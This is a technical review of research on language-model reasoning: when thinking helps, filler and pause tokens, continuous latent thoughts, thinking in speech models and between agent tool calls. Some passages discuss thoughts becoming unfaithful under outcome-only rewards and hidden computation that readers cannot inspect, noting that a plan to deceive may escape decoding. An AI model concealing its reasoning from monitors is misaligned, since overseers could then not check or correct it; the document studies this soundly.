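In two experiments, the same kind of training worked better without thoughts. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) reports this for recognising emotions, and suggests that the thoughts used in the first stage of training were noisy and that writing them distracted the model from the task. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), a model trained to predict numerical values also did worse on one dataset when it reasoned first. Both tasks are narrow, and better thoughts might still help.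 *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite result for theory-of-mind questions, which ask what people in a story believe or want. Training without thoughts improved performance on them, but training with thoughts improved it more.

The evidence does not show a simple pattern in which thinking helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. On simple letter tasks, such as recognising palindromes, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking hurt Qwen3.6-27B and made essentially no difference to Gemma4-31B. But *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found gains on factual questions that mostly needed a single step, apparently because writing about a subject helps a model retrieve what it knows. On theory-of-mind questions, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) attributes the harm from long reasoning to the most complex problems and found that extra effort made no significant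 difference on simpler ones.

### How current models decide when to think

Qwen3, released in April 2025, let users turn thinking on or off with a written command. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, most labs found it hard to train one model with both modes. Many current models select the mode without a command.

According to *Steering thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation in December 2026, Claude assesses each request and decides whether to think and for how long. It may answer a simple factual question immediately, but it thinks longer about a difficult debugging task. A customer who cannot switch thinking off may therefore still receive some replies without it.

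Customers can influence the decision with an effort setting that has five levels, from low to max. The default is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 and high on most other models. No level guarantees that the model will think. Customers can also ask for more thinking with a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding", but asking for less does not always work. In Anthropic's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. Customers pay for all thinking tokens, even if they see only a summary or nothing.

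The effort setting is not a clean experimental control. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that higher effort also makes Claude read more files, run more tests and work longer before checking with the user, any of which could improve the result.

Two papers show how developers could train models to make such decisions. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) fine-tunes a model on two replies to every question, one with a thought and one without, each with a token marking which kind it is. The researchers did not label which questions need thought, so that the model could learn this through reinforcement learning. To shorten thoughts, *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) penalizes a long attempt only when the model already solves the problem and has found a shorter solution. Outputs became 20 to 40%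 shorter, with similar or better accuracy.

### What happens to a thought that nobody judges

Wu, Lan and colleagues hid the thoughts from the judge because no available judge could evaluate them, and because the user only needs a good reply. When Bhaskar and colleagues later had their reward model score the thought and the reply together, the average over their seven main tests fell from 42.1 to 36.4. The reward model was trained on people's preferences between replies, so it was probably a poor judge of rough plans.

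Judging only the reply lets the model include in its thoughts drafts, mistakes and criticism that would look bad to a user. But training then rewards a thought only through the reply that follows it, so it does not penalize a false or unreadable thought if the judge still prefers the reply. TPO's thoughts remained in English, which the model already wrote well, but they became 61% shorter with the generic prompt and 30% shorter with the specific one.

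One of TPO's examples is about the smallest dog breed. In its thought, the model drafts an answer that gives the Chihuahua's average height as 15 to 23 cm, then evaluates the draft and considers adding "interesting facts or tidbits" to make the reply more engaging. In the final reply, it says that exceptional Chihuahuas can reach "a mere 10 inches (25 cm)", which is taller than the average range in the draft. The thought contained the figures needed to catch the mistake, but training rewarded the model only for replies the judge liked.

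In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how thoughts change when only the answer earns a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with checkable answers. To test how much an answer depended on the thought, they cut the thought off at different points and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer changed. This dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for a second model to work out the answer from the thought alone. Where both measures ended low, training without any reasoning gave similar accuracy, so those thoughts had become almost unnecessary.

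Chat may be different, since shortening the thoughts in Bhaskar and colleagues' model clearly made its replies worse. But a thought can be useful without being faithful, that is, without showing what determined the reply.

Training can also reward the thought itself, if the judge has specific criteria for it. In *R2-Write*, Liu and colleagues gave a reflection a positive score only if it identified a real problem and proposed a suitable change that was then made in the final text. Adding this reward raised the WritingBench score from 82.2 to 83.8. The reward ties the model's thought to what it then writes, at least for revisions that another model can recognise.

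## Thinking without readable words: pause tokens, filler tokens and continuous thoughts

A model's accuracy can rise while its thoughts reveal less about the answer, as happened on some of the puzzles above. One explanation is that producing a thought gives the model extra computation before it answers. Wei and colleagues tried to isolate this effect by having a model write only dots. Later experiments used dots and other meaningless filler tokens, pause tokens (special tokens that only delay the answer), and continuous thoughts, which are internal states that go back into the model without becoming words.

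### What an extra token adds

A transformer passes every token through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the model updates each token's hidden state using information from earlier positions. The hidden state at the top layer gives the probabilities for the next token. The larger model in *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) has 24 layers, so it performs 24 steps in sequence before each token, however hard that token is to predict.

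If ten meaningless tokens are added to a question, a 24-layer model computes ten more hidden states at every layer, and each can draw on a different part of the question. But information only moves from lower layers to higher ones, so later positions can use a result from layer 20 only in layers 21 to 24. The extra tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but it is still limited to 24 layers of computation in sequence.

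When the model writes a token, it turns the state at its top layer into a word, which goes back to the bottom layer as the next input. In the apple problem, the model writes the result of 23 − 20 as "3" and can then use all its layers again to work on 3 + 6. Goyal and colleagues estimate that $M$ written tokens and $L$ layers allow roughly $M \times L$ steps in sequence, or about 240 for ten tokens and 24 layers.

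### The limit on filler

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) turns this into a precise limit by extending a theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal. The theorem covers transformers with a fixed number of layers that store each internal number in about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the input length. If such a transformer answers immediately, it can only solve problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and polynomially many gates in $n$, where a gate may take a majority vote over its inputs.

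Now add $p(n)$ filler tokens, where $p$ is any polynomial. The circuit that simulates the transformer on the longer input has

$$\text{depth} = O(1), \qquad \text{size} = \text{poly}(n + p(n)) = \text{poly}(n)$$

so the transformer is still limited to TC⁰.

Written chains of thought remove this limit. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the known results in *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs*. A transformer can simulate any finite automaton (a machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed set of states) if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input length. With polynomially many steps, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. For example, a finite automaton can easily work out where five cups end up after a long series of shuffles. No TC⁰ circuit can do this for every length of series, on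 the standard assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

These results show what some transformer could do as inputs grow longer, not what a model will learn in training. A model with 60 layers can follow a short chain of steps without writing anything, and filler tokens may help it do so more reliably. Within TC⁰, filler tokens probably also let transformers solve more of the problems that require checking many combinations at once.

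### Thinking after the input or while reading it

Reasoning models usually read the whole question and then think, whereas Quiet-STaR thinks while it reads. Zubić and colleagues proved that the timing can matter a great deal, but for state-space models, which carry a memory of fixed size forward instead of looking back at earlier text. Their test problem gives a starting number followed by several lookup tables with $N$ entries each. The model has to look up the number in the first table, look up the result in the second, and so on. For an $L$-layer model to get through $L + 3$ tables, it needs

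$$d^2 p = \Omega\left(\frac{N}{L^3}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each layer's memory and $p$ is the number of bits per value. With a fixed number of layers, $d^2p$ must therefore grow at least in proportion to the size of the tables.

Thinking after the last table does not relax this requirement, because the model can then use only what it has stored. If the model can insert one thought after every entry it reads, a single layer is enough and the memory only needs to grow with $\log N$, because the model can update its current number before the next entry arrives.

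Zubić and colleagues consider the timing less important for a transformer because it can look back at the tables. The advantage also depends on carrying each thought's result forward, which Quiet-STaR does not do.

### Pause tokens

Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters from scratch, on 200 billion tokens of web text. For the pause version, they inserted pause tokens at random into 10% of the positions and trained the model to predict only the ordinary tokens. They then fine-tuned it on each test task with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer, and ignored its output until the last pause.

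They also tried adding pauses at only one of the two stages. The table gives scores in percent for the larger model, with whichever number of pauses worked better. SQuAD tests answering questions from a given passage, Natural Questions tests recall of facts, and HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible next sentence.

| | No pauses | Only in fine-tuning | Only in pretraining | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
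| GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| SQuAD | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

When pause tokens were used only in fine-tuning, the score on CommonsenseQA rose by 1.9 points and the score on GSM8K fell by 0.6. Both changes are smaller than the spread between repeated runs, which was nearly 3 points on CommonsenseQA and up to 1 point on GSM8K. Quiet-STaR also started from a model that had finished ordinary pretraining, and it gained far more on CommonsenseQA, though under a different test procedure.

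With pauses at both stages, the gains of 7.9 points on CommonsenseQA and 19.5 on SQuAD are too large to be noise, but the one-point gain on GSM8K could be. The SQuAD gain disappeared in the 130-million-parameter model, perhaps because a small model lacks the capacity to make use of the extra positions.

The models that had pauses only in pretraining answered without them, which provides a control that Quiet-STaR lacked. These models gained little, so most of the improvement on SQuAD and CommonsenseQA came from pausing when answering. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, and that a short fine-tuning run can't undo this. The model may also get too little practice with pauses in fine-tuning, which has far fewer examples than pretraining.

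### Dots on a problem that suits them

Pfau and colleagues chose a task that needs a lot of computation but can be split into independent parts. In 3SUM, the model is given a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each position's sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three strings add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and the second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

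They trained a small transformer from scratch, with 4 layers and 34 million parameters, on 10 million examples. With 12 strings in the list, the model reached 100% accuracy when it had dots before the answer. Without the dots, it stayed at 66%, close to chance, even after five times as much training. With 6 strings, it learned the task with or without the dots.

The dots can help because each one can handle a different pair of strings, and no pair depends on the result of another. One layer adds up the pairs, the next checks whether a third string completes any of them, and the answer position detects whether any check succeeded. To test whether the dots contributed to the computation, the researchers froze the trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them.

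Models trained only on sequences with dots did no better than models without dots. Models learned to use the dots when half of the training examples instead spelled out the sum of every pair in order, which showed them a method they could carry out in parallel. Pfau and colleagues also tried written reasoning closer to how a person would work, checking the second digit of a triple only if the first digits add up to zero. Each step then depends on the one before, and in eight of nine runs the models learned nothing they could apply to dots. Most human reasoning is serial in this way, so the researchers expected ordinary text to be poor training for using filler.

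### Recent large models use filler without special training

Early tests matched that expectation, with Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gaining nothing from filler. In December 2025, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reported that this had changed. Greenblatt made models answer immediately after either the problem alone or the problem followed by filler that counted "1 2 3" and so on. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%. On generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised it from 46.8% to 58.7%. On the competition problems, dots, "lorem ipsum" dummy text and repeating the problem five times each worked about as well as counting.

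The announcement of extra space might have improved accuracy on its own. Greenblatt tested this by keeping the announcement and leaving out the filler. Accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as without either. Calling the filler numbers "distractor tokens" did not reduce the gain.

The gain is modest compared with that from written reasoning. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Several models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no measurable gain from filler on either set. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7 points on the competition problems but fell from 53.2% to 31.8% on arithmetic.

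In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on similar arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers, with counting from 1 to 100 as filler. These are some of their results, in percent.

| | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
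| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. However, Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers write the start of that model's reply, and they warn that this may have affected which attempts they counted. GPT-5.5 already scored 99.8% on arithmetic without filler, so the test was too easy to show whether filler helps it.

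The choice of filler also matters more than it would if filler only added computation. Counting as filler did not improve Qwen3-235B's multiplication, but some other sequences did, and the best ones changed when the prompt contained no solved examples. Without examples, the model still improved at multiplication when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the question. That gain cannot have come from extra work on the problem, but the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

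The effect of model size is also unclear. In Greenblatt's tests, the strongest models tended to gain most. But *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), which tested open models on multiple-choice questions, found that smaller models gained more. Spaces, line breaks and similar tokens raised scores by up to 12.4 points. A line break can also change how a model formats its reply, so it is harder to attribute gains on these questions to extra computation.

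The best evidence that models can use filler positions for computation comes from *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). One of its tasks gives small systems of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. It helped only when placed after the question.

Solving these equations takes several dependent steps, but the chain is short enough to fit into the model's layers, so it doesn't conflict with the limit on filler. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers with and without filler. Filler spread the computation across many positions, whereas without it the whole chain had to form at the answer position. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the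 model wrote it down.

### Coconut: feeding a hidden state back

A continuous thought carries information from the model's top layer back to its input, as a written token does, but without converting it into a word. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), mostly at Meta, introduced the method, called Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. In latent mode, the model uses the top layer's hidden state directly as the next input, in place of a word embedding. After a fixed number of these thoughts, it switches back to words and answers.

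A hidden state can represent several possibilities at once, whereas a word is a single choice from a vocabulary. A hidden state can also change by a small amount, so ordinary training can adjust the thoughts directly, without the reinforcement learning that Quiet-STaR used.

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in stages:

1. Train on questions with full written chains of thought.
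2. Replace the first written step with continuous thoughts (two per step for mathematics, one for logic puzzles), and train the model to predict the remaining steps and the answer.
3. Replace the first two steps, then the first three, and so on until no written reasoning is left.

The loss covers only the remaining text, so it trains continuous thoughts to help predict that text rather than to reproduce the steps they replaced. Training is slow because $n$ thoughts require $n + 1$ sequential passes through the model.

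The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K and ProsQA. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles in which the model must find a path through statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus". The puzzles contain many dead ends.

| GPT-2, trained on | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Direct answers with pauses | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Stages, with the removed steps replaced by nothing | 21.6 | 95.5 |
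| Stages, with pauses in place of steps | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Stages, with continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Continuous thoughts without stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Full written chains of thought | 42.9 | 77.5 |

The GSM8K rows show roughly where Coconut's gain over direct answers comes from. Training in stages added 5.1 points, even with nothing in place of the removed reasoning steps. Putting pause tokens there, which adds width, brought another 2.5 points. Feeding the hidden state back instead, which adds sequential steps, brought 10.0 more. Written reasoning still scored 8.8 points higher than Coconut, though it used about 25 tokens per problem compared with about 8.

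Coconut is best known for its result on ProsQA, where it beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. But a model trained on the same staged schedule, with nothing replacing the written reasoning steps as they were removed, came within 1.5 points of Coconut, so nearly all of the gain came from the training schedule.

The same comparison weakens Hao and colleagues' explanation for Coconut's success on these puzzles. When they interrupted the model after one continuous thought and made it continue in words, it spread its probability over several possible next steps. They interpret this as searching several paths at once. In one puzzle, the model favoured a branch after the first thought and dropped it after the second. Coconut may well search this way, but a model without continuous thoughts solved almost as many puzzles.

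CODI, a later method from 2025, trains continuous thoughts differently, by having a student model that uses them learn from a teacher that reasons in words. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the student learns to give the right answer and to match the teacher's hidden states at certain steps. The paper studies CODI and Coconut in models of up to 4 billion parameters, still far smaller than those in the filler-token tests.

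Coconut and CODI both learn from written reasoning before they can reason without it. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut on questions and answers alone, it did no better than a model that answered directly.

### What a reader can still recover

A person can read a written thought and check its arithmetic, even if it is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *The Latent Space* that the individual numbers in a hidden state have no plain meaning. With filler tokens, the reader sees the same row of dots for every question.

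Researchers can recover some of the content of continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues applied the model's output layer to its first continuous thought while solving a word problem, which produced probabilities for words. The most probable words included intermediate results of the calculation.

Brauer and colleagues did this systematically for filler tokens. At every filler position, they applied the output layer to the hidden states from the upper half of the network, subtracted the average over many questions to remove tokens that always appear, and added up the remaining scores. They then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which guessed what the first model was working on without seeing the question or the answer. With the better of two such judges, the guesses included the true intermediate values in 82 to 94% of cases, across two models and four kinds of task.

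To test whether the model uses this content, they replaced the stored states at the filler positions of one question, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, with those from a question about a different fact. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and in 13% of cases it became the model's answer. When the model added two facts incorrectly, the decoded states often contained both facts but not their sum, which shows where the calculation failed.

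The high rates depend partly on the judge's own knowledge. In the task that adds two facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements, DeepSeek V3's two highest-scoring numbers were the correct pair in only 35% of cases. The judge identified the correct pair in 82% of cases. It still did so in 39% of cases when the researchers replaced the two numbers in its list with random ones, presumably because the list also contained the names of the elements.

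The intermediate values in all these tasks also fit into a word or a number, but a plan or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single token. The main reported rates cover only questions the model answered correctly. The method requires the model's hidden states, which outsiders cannot obtain for Claude, Gemini or GPT models. Brauer and colleagues did not test a model trained to hide its computation from this kind of decoding.

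## Inner monologue in speech models

The phrase "inner monologue" was used for robots before it was used for speech models. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) had a language model plan a robot's actions and, after each action, added feedback from success detectors, object recognisers and people to the model's prompt. This early method resembles the interleaved thinking that tool-using agents now do. In speech models, the phrase refers to text that a model generates while it listens and talks. These models have much less time to think than models in written chat, because the user hears every second of thinking as silence.

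### Moshi's text stream

Moshi, which the French research lab Kyutai released in 2024, can take in and produce speech at the same time. Every 80 milliseconds, it receives eight audio tokens of the user's voice and generates one text token and eight audio tokens of its own. It predicts the text token first so that it can use it to predict the audio tokens.

Speech takes up more steps than its text has tokens, so Moshi's developers had to spread the text out. They used Whisper, a speech-recognition model, to find when each word starts in the training recordings. A word's text tokens begin at the corresponding step, padding tokens fill the time until the next word, and a special token marks the end of the padding. If "has" starts 0.4 seconds after "now", the stream contains "now", three padding tokens, the end marker and then "has". About 65% of the text stream in English conversation is padding.

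To test the text stream, the developers had versions of the model continue three-second recordings. Whisper transcribed the results, and a small language model scored the transcripts. Adding the text stream lowered the negative log-likelihood from 3.65 to 2.77, or perplexity from about 38 to 16 if the figures are averages per token. The transcripts also grew from 602 to 1,920 characters, which is an improvement because weak speech models tend to fall silent. None of the other changes they tested helped as much.

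But Moshi's monologue is the text of what it says, not reasoning about what to say. In the apple problem, the stream would contain "nine" but not "23 − 20 = 3". The monologue makes Moshi more fluent, but Moshi still has to answer without reasoning first, and it solved only 8.7% of GSM8K problems when they were read aloud.

### Thinking while the user talks

*Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (Shih, Raj and colleagues, 2025) adds reasoning to the same text stream. In the first version, Moshi waits for the end of the question, writes a silent chain of thought, and then speaks. It also transcribes the user's words as it listens, with a delay of about half a second.

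This version raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 30.2% to 77.7%. Without the transcript it reached only 55.8%, so nearly half of the gain depended on writing down what the user had said. Some speech models do something similar internally. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) applied the output layer to the hidden states of models trained on sequences that mix speech and text. In their controlled comparison, 49% of spoken words had their written form among the ten most likely tokens at some layer, although no one had trained the model to transcribe. The share fell below 6% in models without text pretraining or without the mixed sequences.

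Shih and colleagues also trained Moshi on questions and answers alone, without written thoughts. This lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 8.7% to 3.5%, while training with written thoughts raised it to 17.5%, so the questions and answers alone don't explain the gain. Moshi had sometimes reasoned aloud before answering, and training on bare answers seems to have stopped this.

These written thoughts averaged 119 tokens. At Moshi's pace of 12.5 tokens per second, that means 9.5 seconds of silence. The researchers therefore trained Moshi to start thinking before the user finishes. They chose the starting point in each training example with a measure called question completeness. For a question of $N$ words, a separate language model estimates the distribution $X_p$ of the reasoning and answer given only the first $p$ words. Completeness is then

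$$\zeta(p) = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(X_N \,\|\, X_p)}{D_{\text{KL}}(X_N \,\|\, X_0)}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The score is 0 before the first word and 1 after the last. In "What is the capital of France, is it New York or Paris?", a model can start after "France" and ignore the rest. In the training examples, the thought starts at the first word where the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.75. The measure isn't needed afterwards, because Moshi learns to generate the token that opens a thought by itself.

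At that point the text stream is still transcribing the user, so the thought goes into the padding between words. Switching tokens mark each change between transcript and thought. In one example, a thought starts with "First find half of", stops while Moshi transcribes the user's next words, "How long did it take Anna to finish", and then resumes.

The gaps hold few tokens. If Moshi starts thinking four seconds before the end of a question, it has 50 steps, of which about 32 are free, and the switching tokens use some of those. A 119-token thought would still need about seven more seconds after the user stops speaking. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) points out that short questions that need a lot of reasoning are the hardest case for this approach.

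Shih and colleagues then shortened the thoughts with DPO, which trains on preferred pairs and was also used in TPO. They sampled several outputs with an early start and trained Moshi to prefer short, correct ones to incorrect ones. The table gives accuracy in percent and the delay between the end of the question and the start of the reply, converted from steps to seconds. SIQA and PIQA are the social and physical questions from the Fast Quiet-STaR tests.

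| | No thoughts | Thinking after the question | Early thinking | Early thinking with DPO | Delay before and after DPO (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 30.2 | 77.7 | 62.8 | 65.4 | 3.9 → 1.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 21.5 | 59.8 | 43.2 | 46.0 | 4.0 → 1.1 |
| SIQA | 22.8 | 56.1 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 4.0 → 1.0 |
| PIQA | 23.8 | 56.9 | 40.7 | 46.0 | 3.7 → 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 8.7 | 16.1 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 6.1 → 3.9 |

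The paper claims a 70% reduction in delay without loss of accuracy relative to the previous early-thinking model. Compared with thinking after the question, the final model scores 12.3 points lower on ARC-Easy and 10.9 lower on PIQA. The delay on GSM8K fell by only 36%.

### When the sentence turns out differently

Early thinking can go wrong because the model commits to a thought before it has heard the whole question. In one of Shih and colleagues' examples, a user says that their friend Jesse has just finished college and asks whether he will next want to enrol again, get a job or pay for college. The early-thinking model started thinking before it heard "get a job", and its thought drifted to rivers flowing through valleys. It then told the user that this was "an unexpected answer" and repeated it. After preference training, the model started thinking at the same point but took in the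 later words and answered correctly.

A less strange mistake is to treat half a sentence as a whole one. *RetroThinker* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rug that is "5 feet wider than the chair". Moshi first wrote that the rug is 5 feet wide. It marked this step as wrong and, once it had heard that the chair is 3 feet wide, wrote that the rug is 8 feet wide and worked out the rest correctly.

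To teach Moshi to correct its own mistakes, the researchers inserted false steps into solutions, each followed by a marker for "wrong" and a corrected step. They excluded the false steps from the loss so that Moshi would not learn to make them. Invented errors barely helped. Accuracy rose only when they used mistakes that Moshi had made itself and a larger model had corrected. Moshi adds each correction after the wrong step instead of deleting the step, because it can't go back in a live conversation.

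The same experiments show that starting earlier can bring little benefit. Before revision training, a completeness threshold of 95% gave 23% accuracy on GSM8K and a 7.0-second delay. Lowering the threshold to 65% shortened the delay by 0.9 seconds but reduced accuracy by 8 points. Revision training raised the 65% version's accuracy to 21% but increased its delay to 9.1 seconds.

After further training to shorten the thoughts, the best version used the 95% threshold and scored 11 points higher than an ordinary model that thinks after the question, with nearly the same delay. It revised a step in only 7.2% of the test questions. Even if each of these revisions corrected an answer, they would account for only 7.2 of the 11 points, so the training must have improved the model in some other way too. In the 65% version, 32% of revisions took in new information from the user, 23% fixed a logical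 mistake, and 42% only repeated a step that Moshi had wrongly marked as false.

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models*, let a version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B think while the user speaks but forbid it to answer until the user has finished. Every half second, the model either waits or writes a short thought, which it can read at all later steps. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and thoughts written soon after the user said something that mattered. Accuracy over six sets of spoken questions rose from 67.6% to 70.3%, close to the 70.8% that the original model reached when it heard the whole question before thinking.

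That comparison favours the trained model, because the model that heard the whole question before thinking had no such training. There was also little delay to remove, since the original model needed only 10.3 tokens when it did all its thinking at the end. The thought after the end of the question shrank from 10.4 tokens to 9.0. Song and colleagues did not show that replies came faster, because they counted tokens instead of seconds and their test system reprocessed all the audio at every step.

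### Thinking while speaking

A model can also think during its own reply. In *Thinking-while-speaking*, Du, Yan and colleagues at Huawei (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to alternate silent thoughts with spoken sentences. In one example, Djibo is 17, and five years ago his age and his sister's added up to 35. Asked how old his sister is now, the model silently computes 35 − 12 = 23, says "At that time, his sister was 23 years old", and adds the five years while that sentence plays.

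Whether the listener notices depends on speed. Suppose a ten-word sentence takes 4 seconds to play and a pause of half a second after it sounds natural. The next sentence has 13 tokens, and turning it into sound takes another 0.25 seconds. The model must then finish writing within 4.25 seconds. At $v$ tokens per second, the number of thought tokens that fit is

$$n = 4.25\,v - 13$$

Du and colleagues built their training data with about four thought tokens per spoken token, or about 52 for this sentence. The table compares that with a 500-token thought.

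| Tokens per second | Thought tokens that fit | Extra silence, 52-token thought | Extra silence, 500-token thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 40 | 1.0 s | 36.8 s |
| 40 | 157 | none | 8.6 s |
| 160 | 667 | none | none |

The model has almost all of its time for inner monologue while the assistant is talking. At 40 tokens per second, it could generate only 20 tokens during the half-second pause, too few to finish writing the next sentence.

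To keep thoughts short enough, Du and colleagues rewarded the model for staying near a target length $L_{\text{target}}$. A thought of length $L_i$ earned

$$r_i = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \left(\frac{L_i - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}/2}\right)^2\right)$$

so a thought 50% too long or too short earned nothing. Further rewards were for correct final answers and, among those, for fluent speech.

The alternating model averaged 49.3% over four sets of logic and mathematics questions. The same model scored 51.1% when trained to think first and 36.9% when trained to speak a brief chain of thought immediately. The alternating model's 12-point lead over the brief version is partly due to a weak baseline. On the spoken mathematics test, prompting alone for a brief chain of thought scored 69.4%, and training lowered this to 53.2%. The alternating model scored 74.4%, only 5 points above prompting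 alone.

The delay is harder to assess because the paper only marks whether each method gives an "instant response". In the paper's formula, a reply starts with a thought, so the user has to wait for that first thought. In an illustration in the paper, the model avoids this wait by starting with "OK, let's see".

Speaking early also risks letting the user hear a mistake before the model can correct it. If a later thought shows that a spoken sentence was wrong, the model has to contradict itself aloud. Du and colleagues' model also has no way to handle interruptions from the user, when it would most need to change its plan.

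### Filling the silence

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets the main model think without interruption while a second, much smaller model comments on its progress. The comments draw on the main model's hidden states but do not read out its thoughts. The table gives accuracy on spoken mathematics problems at a thinking speed of 40 tokens per second.

| | Accuracy (%) | Silence during thinking (s) |
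|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.5 | not reported |
| Thinking first | 88.5 | 12.82 |
| Thinking with spoken remarks | 87.6 | 0.36 |

The remarks hide the wait but lengthen it by 4.3 seconds on average, because a remark that has started must finish before the answer can begin. Faster hardware increases this delay. At 160 tokens per second, the thinking would take only about 3 seconds, but the remarks would add 5.7. A fast system might serve its users better by staying silent. Even so, when people compared 50 of the replies with versions that stayed silent during the thinking, they preferred the ones with remarks 85% of the time.

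A remark can also let the user catch a misunderstanding. In a scenario that Ao and colleagues simulated, a user says the shore is 64 seconds away, and the assistant remarks that the distance must be 64 feet. The user corrects it before it reaches an answer. The system cannot yet be interrupted this way, and the researchers have not tested how often its remarks would reveal such a mistake.

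## Thinking between tool calls: keeping or deleting earlier thoughts

Agents are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Speech models have to fit their thoughts into the gaps of a conversation, but agents can think about the result of each tool call before they act again. A long task may produce hundreds of such thoughts, and developers have to decide whether to keep the old ones for the model to reread.

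### A tool that does nothing

In March 2025, Anthropic published a simple way to make Claude 3.7 Sonnet think between tool calls. The model could already think before it started to respond, but that thinking couldn't take account of tool results that arrived later. Anthropic therefore defined a tool called "think", which Claude calls like any other tool, with a thought as the input. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *The "think" tool* that this tool does nothing. According to its description, it only appends the thought to the log.

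Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, in which simulated customers ask for help and the agent has to follow a company's rules. In the airline part, the success rate rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when Claude had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests. Without the prompt, the tool did about as well as Claude's ordinary thinking, and both were better than the baseline but well below 57%. In the retail part, where the rules are simpler, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, it added 1.6% on average. Anthropic compared 30 runs with the tool and 144 without, so that gain is unlikely to be chance. The tool did not help when a task needed only one tool call or had few rules to follow.

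The think tool also made thoughts last longer. A tool call is part of the conversation, so Claude could reread the thought at every later step. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* still described ordinary thoughts from earlier turns as being removed automatically. This difference may partly explain why the think tool helped in τ-bench conversations with many customer messages, but the published results can't separate it from the benefit of thinking at a better moment.

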